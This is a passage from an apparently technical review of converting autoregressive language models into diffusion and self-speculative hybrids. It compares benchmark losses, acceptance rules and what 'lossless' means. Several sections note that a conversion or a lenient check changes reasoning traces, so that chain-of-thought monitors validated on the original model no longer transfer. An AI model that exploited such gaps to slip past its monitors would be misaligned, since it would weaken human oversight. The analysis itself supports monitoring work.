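| Peng and colleagues' method | Qwen3, up to 4B | 50 billion, or 0.8 billion repeated | Hidden states, position of the outputs | Yes |
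| PreDiff-LM | GPT-2 | About 5.9 billion, with repeats | Causal reading of the prompt | Yes, in the answer |

### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma is the most fully documented conversion of a recent model. Google DeepMind started from the released weights of Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the conversion took less than 10% of the number of tokens used to train Gemma 4. Gemma 4 had already finished its training as an assistant, so DiffusionGemma inherited its thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It also inherited the ability to use images and long contexts.

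DiffusionGemma uses the same weights to read the prompt into the cache with causal attention, as Gemma 4 does, and then to fill a 256-token canvas with bidirectional attention, using uniform noise. According to Google's developer guide, the model then rereads the finished canvas with causal attention and adds it to the cache. PreDiff-LM has a similar division, but in DiffusionGemma the answer joins the causal part one canvas at a time. The main addition to Gemma 4's design is a small network that passes the predictions from one denoising step to the next as vectors.

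In the first training stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to restore canvases corrupted with random tokens. Before this stage, the Gemma 4 weights couldn't denoise text at all. After a moderate amount of training, the model gave good results when it answered without thinking, but thinking took much longer to recover. At first, the reasoning often broke down into stuttering or loops.

After this stage, the model wrote well only with many denoising steps. With a limit of 48 steps per canvas, it often began a sensible argument and then kept repeating the same words. The second stage combines reinforcement learning with sampler distillation. The model writes answers using many steps, and training rewards good answers while teaching the model to reach the same quality in fewer steps. In Google DeepMind's tests on expert science questions and programming problems, the average score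 rose by 10 points, and output rose from 5 to nearly 20 tokens per forward pass.

This stage also made the model's answers almost half as long, which helps with speed but leaves less reasoning to read. Reinforcement learning usually makes AR models' answers longer. Google DeepMind acknowledges that DiffusionGemma gives up some of the accuracy that longer reasoning brings.

### What the conversion cost

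Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4, DiffusionGemma in its normal diffusion mode, and the converted weights run as an ordinary AR model. With thinking turned on, the scores include:

| Benchmark | Gemma 4 | Converted weights, run AR | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2026) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| Expert science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
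| Hard mixed reasoning (BigBench EH) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Customer service for a shop (Tau2 Retail) | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| Average of all 19 benchmarks scored from 0 to 100 | 81.6 | 77.4 | 72.8 |

DiffusionGemma scored lower than Gemma 4 on every benchmark. The losses were small on easy tasks and large on hard ones, including a 19-point drop on competition maths. Google DeepMind gives several causes, including a short fine-tuning stage and a second stage that prioritised speed. It also suggests that Gemma 4's architecture and data may not suit diffusion.

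The middle column helps separate two sources of loss. Running the converted weights from left to right removes the effect of generating text by diffusion and recovers about half of the lost points. The other half comes from the change in the weights. Without thinking, the weights account for more of the loss. The averages are 75.7 for Gemma 4, 69.2 for the converted weights run AR, and 66.9 for diffusion, so running AR recovers only about a quarter of the lost points. Without thinking on AIME 2026, Gemma 4 scored 80.0 and the converted weights scored 57.5 in AR mode.

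### Why a working AR mode doesn't make the conversion lossless

DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time because its transformer has the same structure as Gemma 4's. A developer can load the new weights into the old program and run it. The published loss for the first stage scores only the denoised canvas and has no term for next-token prediction, so the survival of this ability is a little surprising. It probably survives because the model still reads its context with causal attention throughout training. (NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, by contrast, trains for AR and diffusion writing together.)

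In autoregressive mode, the converted model produces a left-to-right trace and never revises it. But its output distribution differs from that of Gemma 4, the natural model for comparison, because training changed the probabilities at each position and no acceptance rule corrects for the difference.

The converted model writes shorter answers. Over seven benchmarks with thinking turned on, Gemma 4 averaged 7,207 tokens per answer, while the converted weights averaged 5,184 in AR mode and 4,001 by diffusion. The converted model therefore wrote 28% less than Gemma 4 even when both generated text left to right. Scores can stay similar despite this change. On GSM8K, all three were within half a point of each other.

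Monitoring results for Gemma 4 don't apply to the converted model either, so a developer would have to measure a monitor's flag rate again in whichever mode that model runs.

### Which habits survive

A converted thinking model seems to keep the habit of reasoning in ordinary language before it answers. DiffusionGemma mostly scores higher with thinking than without, so the reasoning text probably still helps. A converted model can also inherit faults. Ma and colleagues expect FLUID to keep its starting model's false statements and weaknesses in reasoning.

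The starting weights don't guarantee that the model keeps these habits. DiffusionGemma had to relearn how to sustain its reasoning, and the second stage then shortened that reasoning. When a prompt includes images, DiffusionGemma also sometimes leaves out the tag that marks the end of its thinking. Software that uses the tag to separate the reasoning from the answer would then misclassify some of the text.

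Rough left-to-right order is even weaker evidence that a diffusion model was converted from an AR model. Ma and colleagues recorded the order in which LLaDA, which had never been an AR model, fills its positions. When it wrote one token per step, it went almost straight from left to right. The next word after a finished passage is often the easiest to predict, so a sampler that picks the positions where the model is most confident tends to move from left to right. When LLaDA wrote four tokens per step, it filled in the beginning and the end first and the middle last. A model that writes in order at one token per step may therefore not do so when it writes several.

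DiffusionGemma finishes its canvases in order, but the finished text within a canvas may not show how the model reached an answer. Google DeepMind asked Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma to work out 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² without thinking, and to give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps, found −25 and added a correction. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 in the next denoising step and settled on −25 as the working formed below. Its finished text contains −25 and the correct working, but neither earlier answer.

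## Can one network draft by diffusion and check itself left to right?

A converted model that can still write one token at a time, such as DiffusionGemma, can check its own drafts. In self-speculation, one network proposes several tokens by diffusion and then verifies them autoregressively, using the same acceptance rule as other speculative decoding. Developers don't need to train a separate drafter or keep it matched to its verifier. But because the same network does both, training it to draft can change what it writes as an AR model.

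Self-checking models predate these hybrids. Sahoo and colleagues trace the idea to 2018 work by Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit, who gave an AR model extra output layers that guessed a block of future tokens. The model kept only the guesses that matched its own greedy choices. Newer designs draft with a diffusion mode instead. *One Call Ahead* (2026) describes the general arrangement, in which the network's masked mode supplies the drafter's distribution q and its causal mode supplies the verifier's distribution p. Set diffusion models can also check their own drafts, because they can predict one position at a time in reading order.

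### TiDAR drafts and checks in the same pass

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *TiDAR*, converted AR models so that one set of weights works with either attention pattern. Training places each text next to an equally long row of masks. The clean tokens attend causally and learn to predict the next token. The masks form blocks, and each mask attends to the others in its block and to the clean text before it. The loss combines the two tasks:

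loss = (α · average next-token loss + average mask loss) / (1 + α)

Here α is between 0 and 1. Ordinary masked diffusion hides a random share of the tokens, but TiDAR hides every token in the second copy. Both losses then cover the same number of positions, which makes them easy to balance. This also trains the model to fill a whole block in one denoising step, as it must when drafting.

During generation, each pass checks one draft and prepares the next. Suppose the text so far is A B C and the previous pass proposed D E F. The next pass processes D E F with causal attention to get the AR probabilities for the check. The same pass also includes three groups of three masks, one continuing from D, one from D E and one from D E F. If the sampler accepts D and E but rejects F, it uses the group that continues from D E as the next draft and discards the other two.

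Preparing for every outcome takes k² masks for a draft of k tokens, so a 16-token draft needs 256. For a single user, these masks mostly use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, until there are too many of them. The method in *One Call Ahead* also drafts and checks in one pass, but it prepares only one draft, based on the text the model had verified before that pass.

In TiDAR, the clean tokens never attend to the masks, so the guesses for the next draft can't influence the probabilities used to check the current one. If they could, the check would no longer follow the model's autoregressive distribution.

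### Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion learns both jobs together

*Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (Fu, Whalen and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of NVIDIA models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each model can write one token at a time (AR mode), fill blocks without an AR check (diffusion mode) or use self-speculation.

The models started as Ministral 3, a family of AR models from the French company Mistral. Fu and colleagues first trained them on another trillion tokens with the ordinary AR loss, and then on 300 billion tokens with a joint loss:

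loss = AR loss + 0.3 · diffusion loss

The diffusion loss is usually the larger of the two, and the factor of 0.3 brings them to a similar size. The chat versions were fine-tuned on a further 45 billion tokens with the same joint loss.

Nemotron trains on noisy and clean copies of the text, as in block diffusion, but its clean copy is strictly causal. In ordinary block diffusion, a token in the clean copy can attend to later tokens in its own block. A next-token loss there would teach the network nothing, because it could copy the answer from its input. Making the clean copy causal allows one pass to compute both the diffusion loss and the next-token loss.

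To find out which parts of the training mattered, Fu and colleagues added them one at a time. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens each time and tested it in diffusion mode on six code and maths benchmarks:

| Training | Average score in diffusion mode |
|---|---|
| Block diffusion alone | 54.23 |
| Plus averaging the loss over all tokens in a batch | 56.35 |
| Plus different mask rates on different processors | 57.06 |
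| Plus the preliminary stage of AR training | 62.80 |
| Plus the AR loss during diffusion training | 70.28 |

The AR loss contributed 7.48 points, the largest single gain. The preliminary stage added 5.74, which is less surprising because it involved a trillion extra tokens. Each row includes all the earlier changes, so the gains might differ if the changes were added in another order.

Fu and colleagues think the AR loss keeps the network focused on the natural order of language, so that it uses less capacity on arbitrary orders. This fits the earlier finding that block diffusion predicts text less accurately as its blocks grow and the number of possible orders increases. When Fu and colleagues varied the weight of the diffusion loss, both modes did best at 0.3, so improving one didn't require making the other worse within the range they tested. At that weight, the averages were 69.77 for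 diffusion and 70.62 for AR. At a weight of 1, they fell to 66.93 and 67.22.

### What joint training does to the AR mode

For someone who reads the trace, the effect on the AR mode matters most, since this mode decides what self-speculation writes. Fu and colleagues trained models on the same number of tokens with and without the diffusion loss and ran them all autoregressively. The base models averaged 72.50 without it and 72.64 with it. The chat models averaged 63.18 and 63.61, but their scores on individual benchmarks moved much more:

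| Benchmark | AR loss only | AR and diffusion losses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 71.66 | 68.65 | −3.01 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 82.93 | 80.49 | −2.44 |
| Basic programs (MBPP) | 83.60 | 85.19 | +1.59 |
| C++ programs (LiveCodeBench) | 24.61 | 28.85 | +4.24 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 36.67 | 33.33 | −3.34 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 26.67 | 33.33 | +6.66 |
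| General knowledge (MMLU) | 79.77 | 79.85 | +0.08 |
| Average of all ten benchmarks | 63.18 | 63.61 | +0.43 |

Some of these changes are probably due to chance. The gain on AIME 2025, for example, is only two problems, and two AR models trained with different random seeds would also differ somewhat. But Fu and colleagues interpret the drop on IFEval as a sign that diffusion training slightly weakens strict instruction following.

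### Nemotron's self-speculation

In its default self-speculation mode, Nemotron adds k masks to the verified text and fills them all in one pass. A second pass processes the draft with causal attention. The sampler keeps the drafted tokens until one differs from the AR mode's output, then adds one token from the AR mode. Each cycle therefore produces the usual 1 to k + 1 tokens in two passes of the full network. A one-pass version works much like TiDAR.

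Fu and colleagues also used LoRA, as FLUID does, to train an adapter that is active only during drafting and so doesn't change the AR mode. The adapter has about 36 million parameters, or 0.4% of the model. Its training loss covers each draft only up to the first rejected token, because the tokens after it continue from text that won't appear in the output. On a benchmark of varied prompts, the adapter raised the average yield from 5.46 tokens per cycle to 6.82, which is 3.41 per pass.

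If both modes decode greedily, self-speculation should score exactly the same as AR mode, apart from rounding. In the tests, it scored slightly lower on average at all three sizes:

| Model size | Average, AR mode | Average, self-speculation | Expert science (GPQA), AR mode | GPQA, self-speculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 55.50 | 55.00 | 39.39 | 35.86 |
| 8 billion | 63.61 | 62.81 | 44.44 | 40.40 |
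| 14 billion | 67.46 | 66.36 | 54.55 | 47.47 |

Fu and colleagues attribute the differences to the GPU using different routines to process one token and several. This is plausible, but rounding differences should raise scores about as often as they lower them. Here the GPQA score fell at every size, though that could still be chance. Repeating the tests in float32 would help settle the question.

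### Uno keeps the AR weights frozen

In Uno, Sahoo and colleagues extend the idea of a draft-only adapter. They freeze the model's weights after ordinary AR training, then train LoRA adapters on every weight matrix to draft by diffusion. If W is one of the AR model's matrices and D is its adapter, the network uses W + D to draft and W alone to check. The adapters add 0.35 billion parameters to Qwen3-8B.

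A gate can turn the adapters on or off separately at each position within a single pass. Suppose the block size B is 4 and the text so far ends with "Water". One cycle then works as follows:

1. The sampler puts three random tokens after "Water". They tell the network nothing about the text and only hold places, as masks would.
2. The network makes its drafting pass. At "Water", the adapters are off, so the output is exactly the AR model's distribution for the next token, and the sampler draws "boils" from it. At the random tokens, the adapters are on, and the outputs give guesses for the three tokens after "boils". Suppose they are "at", "100" and "degrees".
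3. The network makes its checking pass over "boils at 100 degrees" with the adapters off everywhere. This gives the AR model's distribution after each of these tokens.
4. The sampler applies the ordinary acceptance rule to the three guesses. Suppose it keeps "at" but rejects "100". It then draws a replacement, perhaps "about", and discards "degrees".

The cycle has produced three tokens, "boils at about", in two passes. The gate has to turn the adapters off at "Water" so that "boils" comes from the AR distribution, which is why the sampler always accepts it. With the adapters on, "boils" would be another guess to check.

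Even if the sampler rejects the first guess, the cycle yields two tokens, the one it always accepts and the replacement. If it accepts all B − 1 guesses, the checking pass also supplies one more token, for a total of B + 1. Dividing by the two passes gives the bounds on tokens per forward pass:

1 ≤ TPF ≤ (B + 1) / 2

With blocks of four, Uno can therefore generate at most 2.5 tokens per pass. With blocks of 16, the limit is 8.5, but long drafts are rarely accepted in full. An 8-billion-parameter Uno model that Sahoo and colleagues trained from scratch averaged 1.8 tokens per pass with blocks of four, 2.2 with blocks of eight and 2.3 with blocks of 16. Even in the worst case, Uno needs no more passes than plain AR decoding, although each pass processes more positions.

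The network makes all three guesses before the sampler draws "boils", so they can conflict with that word or with one another, as in "New Angeles". The checking pass then removes the errors.

### Training the adapters to imitate the AR model

Uno's training also uses a clean and a noisy copy of the text. With the adapters off, the network processes the clean copy and gives the AR model's probabilities for each next token. With the adapters on, it processes the noisy copy, in which random tokens have replaced the current block, and is trained to give the same probabilities. The adapters therefore learn to match the AR model's predictions rather than the training text itself.

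Sahoo and colleagues tried two measures of the mismatch: Kullback–Leibler divergence and total variation distance, which determines how often the verifier accepts a guess. Training on total variation alone gave 2.39 tokens per pass, compared with 2.23 for the divergence alone or for both weighted equally. In a longer run, enlarging the blocks step by step during training raised the figure from 2.65 to 2.71.

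The training data came from OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning problems, because Qwen's own training data isn't public. As a comparison, Sahoo and colleagues fine-tuned all of Qwen3-8B on the same collection, and it became much worse:

| Benchmark | Original Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on OpenThoughts | Uno with adapters trained on OpenThoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 94.4 | 77.8 | 94.3 |
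| MBPP | 88.7 | 78.1 | 88.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.7 | 53.3 | 69.7 |

The same data that damaged the model's weights did no measurable harm when it trained only the adapters.

The adapters also keep working if the AR model changes later. Sahoo and colleagues trained adapters for their own model before its reinforcement learning and kept them frozen while the AR weights changed. Tokens per pass fell only from 2.25 to 2.10. Any mismatch between the adapters and the new AR weights affects only speed, because the new weights do the checking. The reference model is therefore the one after reinforcement learning.

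*Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) describes Sigma, a model with a similar arrangement. Sigma starts from continuous noise instead of random tokens and drafts 32 positions in one step. It turns off its draft-only parameters for the check, so under greedy decoding its output matches that of its own AR mode, except where two tokens are almost tied.

### Lossless compared with which model?

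Liu and colleagues claim that the 1.5-billion-parameter TiDAR model has "lossless quality" compared with its AR counterpart, and that the 8-billion-parameter model has "minimal loss". Sahoo and colleagues call both TiDAR and Nemotron lossy because conversion changed the original AR weights.

The two groups' claims are compatible, and they don't disagree about the acceptance rule. Sahoo and colleagues say TiDAR's rule recovers exact sampling from its base model, but they object that this base model is no longer the original one. Liu and colleagues mean that the converted model performs as well as its counterpart on benchmarks.

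For Nemotron's chat model, at least four AR models could serve as the reference:

- Ministral 3, from which training started
- the model after the extra trillion tokens of AR training
- a twin trained on the same number of tokens without the diffusion loss
- the finished model in AR mode

Self-speculation with a strict AR check can preserve only the distribution of Nemotron in AR mode, because the other models have different weights. Their results can differ substantially. On the ten benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 chat model averaged 58.02, compared with 63.61 for Nemotron in AR mode. Even with its higher score, Nemotron isn't a lossless copy of the Ministral model.

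How much this matters depends on what the user relied on before. A company that spent months testing a monitor on Ministral 3 would have to repeat the tests on Nemotron, just as it would when moving from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma. A company that starts with Nemotron can test the monitor in AR mode and apply the results to self-speculation, if the check is exact.

Sahoo and colleagues' stricter usage is better for a method that promises to speed up an existing model. Without a named reference, a developer could badly damage a model while converting it and still call the result lossless because it matches the converted model's own damaged AR mode.

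### Equal scores don't show equal distributions

The individual benchmark scores count against the claim that Nemotron preserves its AR twin in practice. The absolute difference between the chat models' scores averaged 2.2 points across the ten benchmarks. Their overall averages differed by only 0.43 points because gains and losses cancelled out.

Even identical scores on every benchmark wouldn't settle the matter. A score is the average of some function f of the text, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If p and q are the two models' distributions over whole texts and f lies between 0 and 1, then

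|average of f under p − average of f under q| ≤ TV(p, q)

where TV is the total variation distance. A difference in true scores therefore proves that the distributions differ by at least that much. Equal scores prove nothing, because the distance could still be anywhere from 0 to 1. For example, one model might solve every problem with a page of reasoning, and another might solve every problem with no reasoning at all. Both score 100%, but their outputs never overlap, and a monitor that reads the reasoning could work on only one of them.

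Tiny differences per token also add up over a long trace. Suppose two AR models differ by an average of 0.001 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence per token, which would change perplexity by only about 0.1%. Over 5,000 tokens the total is 5 nats, so a typical trace would be about 150 times as probable under the model that wrote it as under the other. A monitor might still perform equally well on both, but a developer has to measure its performance directly and can't infer it from similar accuracy.

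Sahoo and colleagues found a case in which benchmarks mostly missed a faulty distribution. Another hybrid, I-DLM, has a version with frozen AR weights and adapters used only for drafting. Its developers argued that its sampler was lossless, but the published sampler always drafts the most probable token and then tests it as if it had drawn the token at random.

Suppose the AR model gives tokens A and B a probability of 50% each, and the drafter gives A 60% and B 40%. The sampler always proposes A and accepts it with probability 0.5/0.6, or 83%. If it rejects A, it writes B, so the output is A 83% of the time instead of 50%. Because the sampler always proposes A, the correct test would use a proposal probability of q = 1 and accept A half the time.

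With adapters that Sahoo and colleagues trained for I-DLM, the published sampler scored 96.0 on GSM8K, the same as plain Qwen3-8B. On a larger set of competition maths problems, it scored 96.3 and Qwen scored 96.2. The clearest fall was on the harder AIME 2025, from Qwen's 70.7 to 63.0. Replacing the published sampler with Uno's raised the AIME 2025 score to 68.7, within the margin of error of Qwen's.

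### What frozen weights guarantee

Frozen weights guarantee that the verifier gives the same next-token probabilities as the original model for any text so far, up to rounding. If the sampler also applies an exact acceptance rule, the output follows the original model's distribution. The I-DLM case shows that the sampler must also be correct.

This covers every property of the text, including ones nobody has thought to measure. For example, the hybrid refuses requests and mentions planted hints in its reasoning as often as the original does.

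Tools that read the original model's internal states should also keep working with Uno, because its checking pass turns the adapters off and so computes the same hidden states for the accepted text as the original model would. Joint training can change the hidden states even when the text stays the same.

Frozen weights are also easy to check. An auditor can compare the hybrid's AR weights with the original file byte by byte, and then only has to inspect the sampler. The weights of TiDAR and Nemotron differ from the originals, so this comparison can't show that the AR mode still behaves like the original model. The auditor would need to compare the probabilities that the two models give to the same texts, and could test only a sample of texts.

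### Is the text still written left to right?

With an exact AR check, all of these designs commit text from left to right and never revise it. They differ in which AR model's text they produce:

| Design and mode | AR reference model that it follows | Commits text left to right? |
|---|---|---|
| TiDAR with an AR check | Its own AR mode | Yes, by the token |
| Nemotron, AR mode | Itself | Yes, by the token |
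| Nemotron, self-speculation with a strict AR check | Its own AR mode | Yes, by the token |
| Nemotron, diffusion mode | None | Yes, by the block |
| Uno added to Qwen3-8B | The original Qwen3-8B | Yes, by the token |
| Sigma, greedy self-speculation | Its own AR mode | Yes, by the token |

When one network both drafts and checks, rejected drafts still play no part in the reasoning that leads to the final text, just as with a separate drafter. But they may be better evidence about the model's internal state than a separate drafter's would be, because drafting and checking use largely the same weights.

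An operator can switch the same Nemotron weights from self-speculation to diffusion mode, so a reader can no longer tell from the model's name how it wrote a trace. The finished text doesn't show the mode either, so a monitoring system would need to log it with the text.

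## What happens when the autoregressive check is relaxed or removed?

Exact verification rejects many usable tokens. In the three-token example, the verifier rejects half of the drafted Bs, although it would write B itself 30% of the time. An operator who accepts slightly different text can loosen the rule so that the verifier rejects fewer tokens, or skip the AR check and publish the diffusion draft unchanged. Either way, the drafter begins to influence the text, and the guarantee about the reference model no longer holds.

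### A looser acceptance rule

Leviathan and colleagues described a lenient form of speculative decoding alongside the exact one. In one version, the verifier accepts a drafted token x with probability

min(1, p(x) / ((1 − a) · q(x)))

Setting a to 0 gives the exact rule, and larger values let more drafts through. With a = 0.2, and replacements still drawn from the residual of the exact method, the three-token example comes out as follows:

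| Token | p | q | Chance of acceptance | Share from accepted drafts | Share from replacements | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The verifier now accepts 77.5% of the drafts instead of 70%, but B makes up 37.5% of the output instead of 30%. q cancels out under the exact rule, but here the output distribution lies a quarter of the way from p to q. A different drafter would therefore shift the output differently, even with the same verifier and the same a.

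The rule limits the change at any one position. With a = 0.2, no token can be more than 1.25 times as probable as it is under the verifier, so a token with zero probability under the verifier never appears.

Small changes accumulate over a long trace. If the same choice came up 1,000 times independently, the reference model would write about 300 Bs and the lenient hybrid about 375. Each count would typically vary by only about 15, so a single trace would usually be enough to tell which one wrote it. Real text has fewer open choices, and leniency changes little where p and q agree. But every altered token becomes context, so the verifier continues from text it would have been less likely to write.

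The changes could matter to a monitor even if they look harmless. Suppose a reasoning model starts 10% of its sentences with "Wait" and rechecks its work, and a drafter that seldom writes "Wait" lowers this to 8%. The share of 20-sentence traces with no recheck then rises from 12% to 19%.

### The best trade at a single token

Zorel, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Diffusion Is a Tale of Two Tradeoffs*, asked how many more drafts a verifier can accept for a given amount of deviation. They replace p with some other target distribution p̃, apply the ordinary acceptance rule to p̃, and require that the total variation distance between p and p̃ be at most ε. The best choice is a linear mixture of verifier and drafter:

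p̃ = (1 − λ) · p + λ · q, with λ = ε / TV(p, q)

The proof uses only the triangle inequality, TV(p, q) ≤ TV(p, p̃) + TV(p̃, q). Since the acceptance rate is 1 − TV(p̃, q), it can't exceed 1 − TV(p, q) + ε, and the mixture reaches that maximum. Each percentage point of deviation therefore raises the acceptance rate by one percentage point. In the example above, TV(p, q) is 0.3, so ε = 0.075 gives λ = 0.25. This produces the same output and acceptance rate (0.775) as a = 0.2.

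Like the mixture, the lenient rule with a always reaches the limit, because the extra drafts it accepts account exactly for its deviation. But the two rules can let in different tokens. In the "New Angeles" example, the lenient rule never accepts "Angeles" after "New", because the verifier gives it no probability, while a mixture with λ = 0.25 writes it 12.5% of the time. Total variation distance is the same for a shift towards nonsense as for an equally large shift towards a synonym, so a mixture that is optimal by this measure may not give the best text.

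The theorem covers the single next token after a fixed prefix, with a target chosen before the drafter proposes anything. Zorel and colleagues point out that it doesn't extend easily to whole sequences.

### Better drafts or a looser check?

An operator with a diffusion drafter can also change the number of denoising steps per draft, K. To see how the two settings interact, Zorel and colleagues measured the average distance between Dream 7B as drafter and Qwen2.5-32B as verifier on 50 grade-school maths problems. If d is this distance, the mixture rule accepts a token with probability 1 − (1 − λ)d and shifts its distribution by λd. Assuming the same acceptance rate at every position, a long draft yields about 1/((1 − λ)d) tokens per verifier pass:

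| Denoising steps | Distance d | Tokens per verifier pass, λ = 0 | Tokens per verifier pass, λ = 0.5 | Deviation per token, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.566 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.517 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.424 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.360 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 0.18 |

Setting λ to 0.5 doubles the yield in every row, but four-step drafts give more tokens with less deviation. They take longer to produce, because drafting time grows roughly linearly with K. The estimates are rough, partly because leniency changes the text that later tokens continue from.

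In tests of speed and accuracy, no single number of denoising steps (K) was best throughout. The most accurate settings tended to combine few steps with a strict check, and the fastest combined more steps with a lenient one. The pattern held for Dream with Qwen on maths and for DiffusionGemma with the larger Gemma 4 31B on expert science questions. Zorel and colleagues got these results with a modified version of Cactus, a rule that raises the drafted token's probability once that token is known. The mixture rule gave similar results.

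Under a lossless check, one drafting step is usually enough because the verifier corrects the draft. A lenient check lets more of the draft's mistakes reach the reader, so draft quality matters more and extra drafting steps are more worthwhile. Each draft also yields more tokens, which spreads the computation for those steps over more text.

Drafters built for one step gain little from running several steps between checks. DFlash and DSpark can't do it because they need fresh hidden states from the verifier. Uno can, but the extra steps almost never helped it. They did help SDAR, a diffusion model trained to generate text on its own, when it drafted for Qwen3-8B.

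All these tests ran with thinking off and answers limited to 512 or 2,048 tokens, so they don't show what leniency does to a long reasoning trace. But some samples suggest how a trace might fail. In one problem, the hybrid had to find the number of students in a class of 50 after a 20% increase. With one denoising step and λ = 0.4, it reached 60 in its working but gave 00 as its final answer. At λ = 0.6, it wrote broken Python code, reported a syntax error and ended by repeating "last". With more denoising steps, it got the problem right at both settings. Zorel and colleagues picked these samples to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

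A reader of the first of these answers might suspect that the final answer wasn't really based on the written working. With a lenient check, such a mismatch can simply be a drafting error that the check let through.

### Leniency and reading order

A drafter that takes several steps may settle a total before the subtotal that leads to it, so the total can influence the subtotal. An exact check removes this influence, but a lenient one lets some of it through. Under a lenient check, even a later word that the verifier rejects can affect the earlier text, because it may have shaped the drafter's distribution q at those positions.

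The sampler still commits tokens from left to right, but those tokens may depend on discarded ones that the reader never sees. If its check were lenient, ReAnchor would have this problem even with one-step drafts, because its drafter reads hidden states from rejected text.

Drafting in several denoising steps may make the output inexact even at λ = 0. Zorel and colleagues prove that the exact rule works if q is the distribution from which the drafter finally drew each token, but their proof treats the verifier's distribution at that position as fixed. That assumption is reasonable for uniform noise if the last step draws all positions independently. But if a masked drafter chooses an earlier word to fit a later one, the verifier's distribution for the later word depends on the draft, as in the "New Jersey" example. Dream's multi-step results at λ = 0 may therefore not be exactly lossless.

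### VIA-SD's quality results

VIA-SD loosens the check by sending many tokens to a verifier that uses less compute. Xian and colleagues make this slim verifier by skipping about 45% of the full model's layers, which they choose with a search that takes 18 to 68 minutes. A token passes if the verifier's probability for it is at least 1 − α times the drafter's. The first tolerance in their tests was 0.5. If both verifiers had the probabilities p from the three-token example, every draft would pass at this setting and the output distribution would be q.

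Their drafters were small AR models. The table compares VIA-SD with ordinary speculative decoding, and the speed-ups are relative to the full model without drafting:

| Test | Full verifier | Score, ordinary | Score, VIA-SD | Speed-up, ordinary | Speed-up, VIA-SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (accuracy) | Gemma2-27B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.32 |
| NaturalQA (accuracy) | Gemma2-27B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 1.54 | 2.61 |
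| TriviaQA (accuracy) | Gemma2-27B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| News summaries (ROUGE-2) | T5 Large | 14.80 | 15.27 | 1.02 | 1.90 |
| English to German (BLEU) | T5 Large | 18.00 | 21.92 | 1.40 | 2.50 |

Across six pairs of models and three question-answering tests, VIA-SD never scored below ordinary speculative decoding. Xian and colleagues say the altered distribution can suit a task's scoring better than the full verifier's own. Many of the gains are only a point or two and could be noise, but the translation gain is large.

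A higher score doesn't help someone who wants the reference model's text. The translation test used greedy decoding, where a lossless method should reproduce the verifier's text apart from differences caused by rounding. VIA-SD raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by almost four points, so it must have changed many of the translations.

Which layers are skipped also matters. When Xian and colleagues skipped layers at random, accuracy on WebQuestions fell from 0.32 to 0.29, and the speed-up fell from 2.32 to 1.62. VIA-SD's text therefore depends on the drafter, the full verifier and the outcome of the layer search.

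### Removing the check

At λ = 1, the mixture is just q, so the verifier accepts every draft and its pass can be skipped. Nemotron's diffusion mode works without an AR check and averages 63.18 over ten benchmarks, close to the AR mode's 63.61. Without the check, though, the sampler needs another way to determine which of its parallel guesses are safe to keep.

Fu and colleagues estimated how fast the diffusion mode could be with an ideal sampler, in what they call a speed-of-light analysis. They first generated a target text slowly, filling only the position with the most confident prediction on each pass. They then searched for a way to reach the same text in fewer passes. At each step, the search found the positions where the network's top guess matched the target and filled as many of them as it could without changing the final text.

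On 713 prompts, with blocks of 32 tokens, this ideal sampler filled an average of 7.60 positions per step, ranging from 3.49 for role-play to 11.26 for multilingual text. Counting the extra pass that refreshes the cache for each block, it produced 6.02 tokens per forward pass, 76.5% more than the 3.41 produced by self-speculation.

Nobody can run this sampler, because it has to know the finished text in advance. The ordinary sampler, which keeps guesses above a confidence threshold, gains only about three tokens per pass at comparable accuracy, on a different set of benchmarks. Fu and colleagues also trained a small network to predict which guesses would match the slow decoding, and it gained about 1.3 times as many tokens at the same accuracy. But the most effective practical method they found was to check the draft with the same model in AR mode. So removing Nemotron's check currently gives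 up the guarantee without an obvious gain in speed.

Self-speculation falls short of the ideal sampler mostly because it needs a second pass. Each two-pass cycle produced only 10% fewer tokens than one step of the ideal sampler. If a single pass could draft and check as well as two do, self-speculation would beat 6.02 and still keep the AR check. Nemotron's one-pass version is designed to do this, but its unusual attention pattern runs too slowly on current software to beat the two-pass version.

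Self-speculation reproduces the AR mode's output, whereas the ideal sampler reproduces what the diffusion mode generates when run slowly. Even the ideal sampler would therefore not restore the AR model's trace.

### More denoising instead of more text

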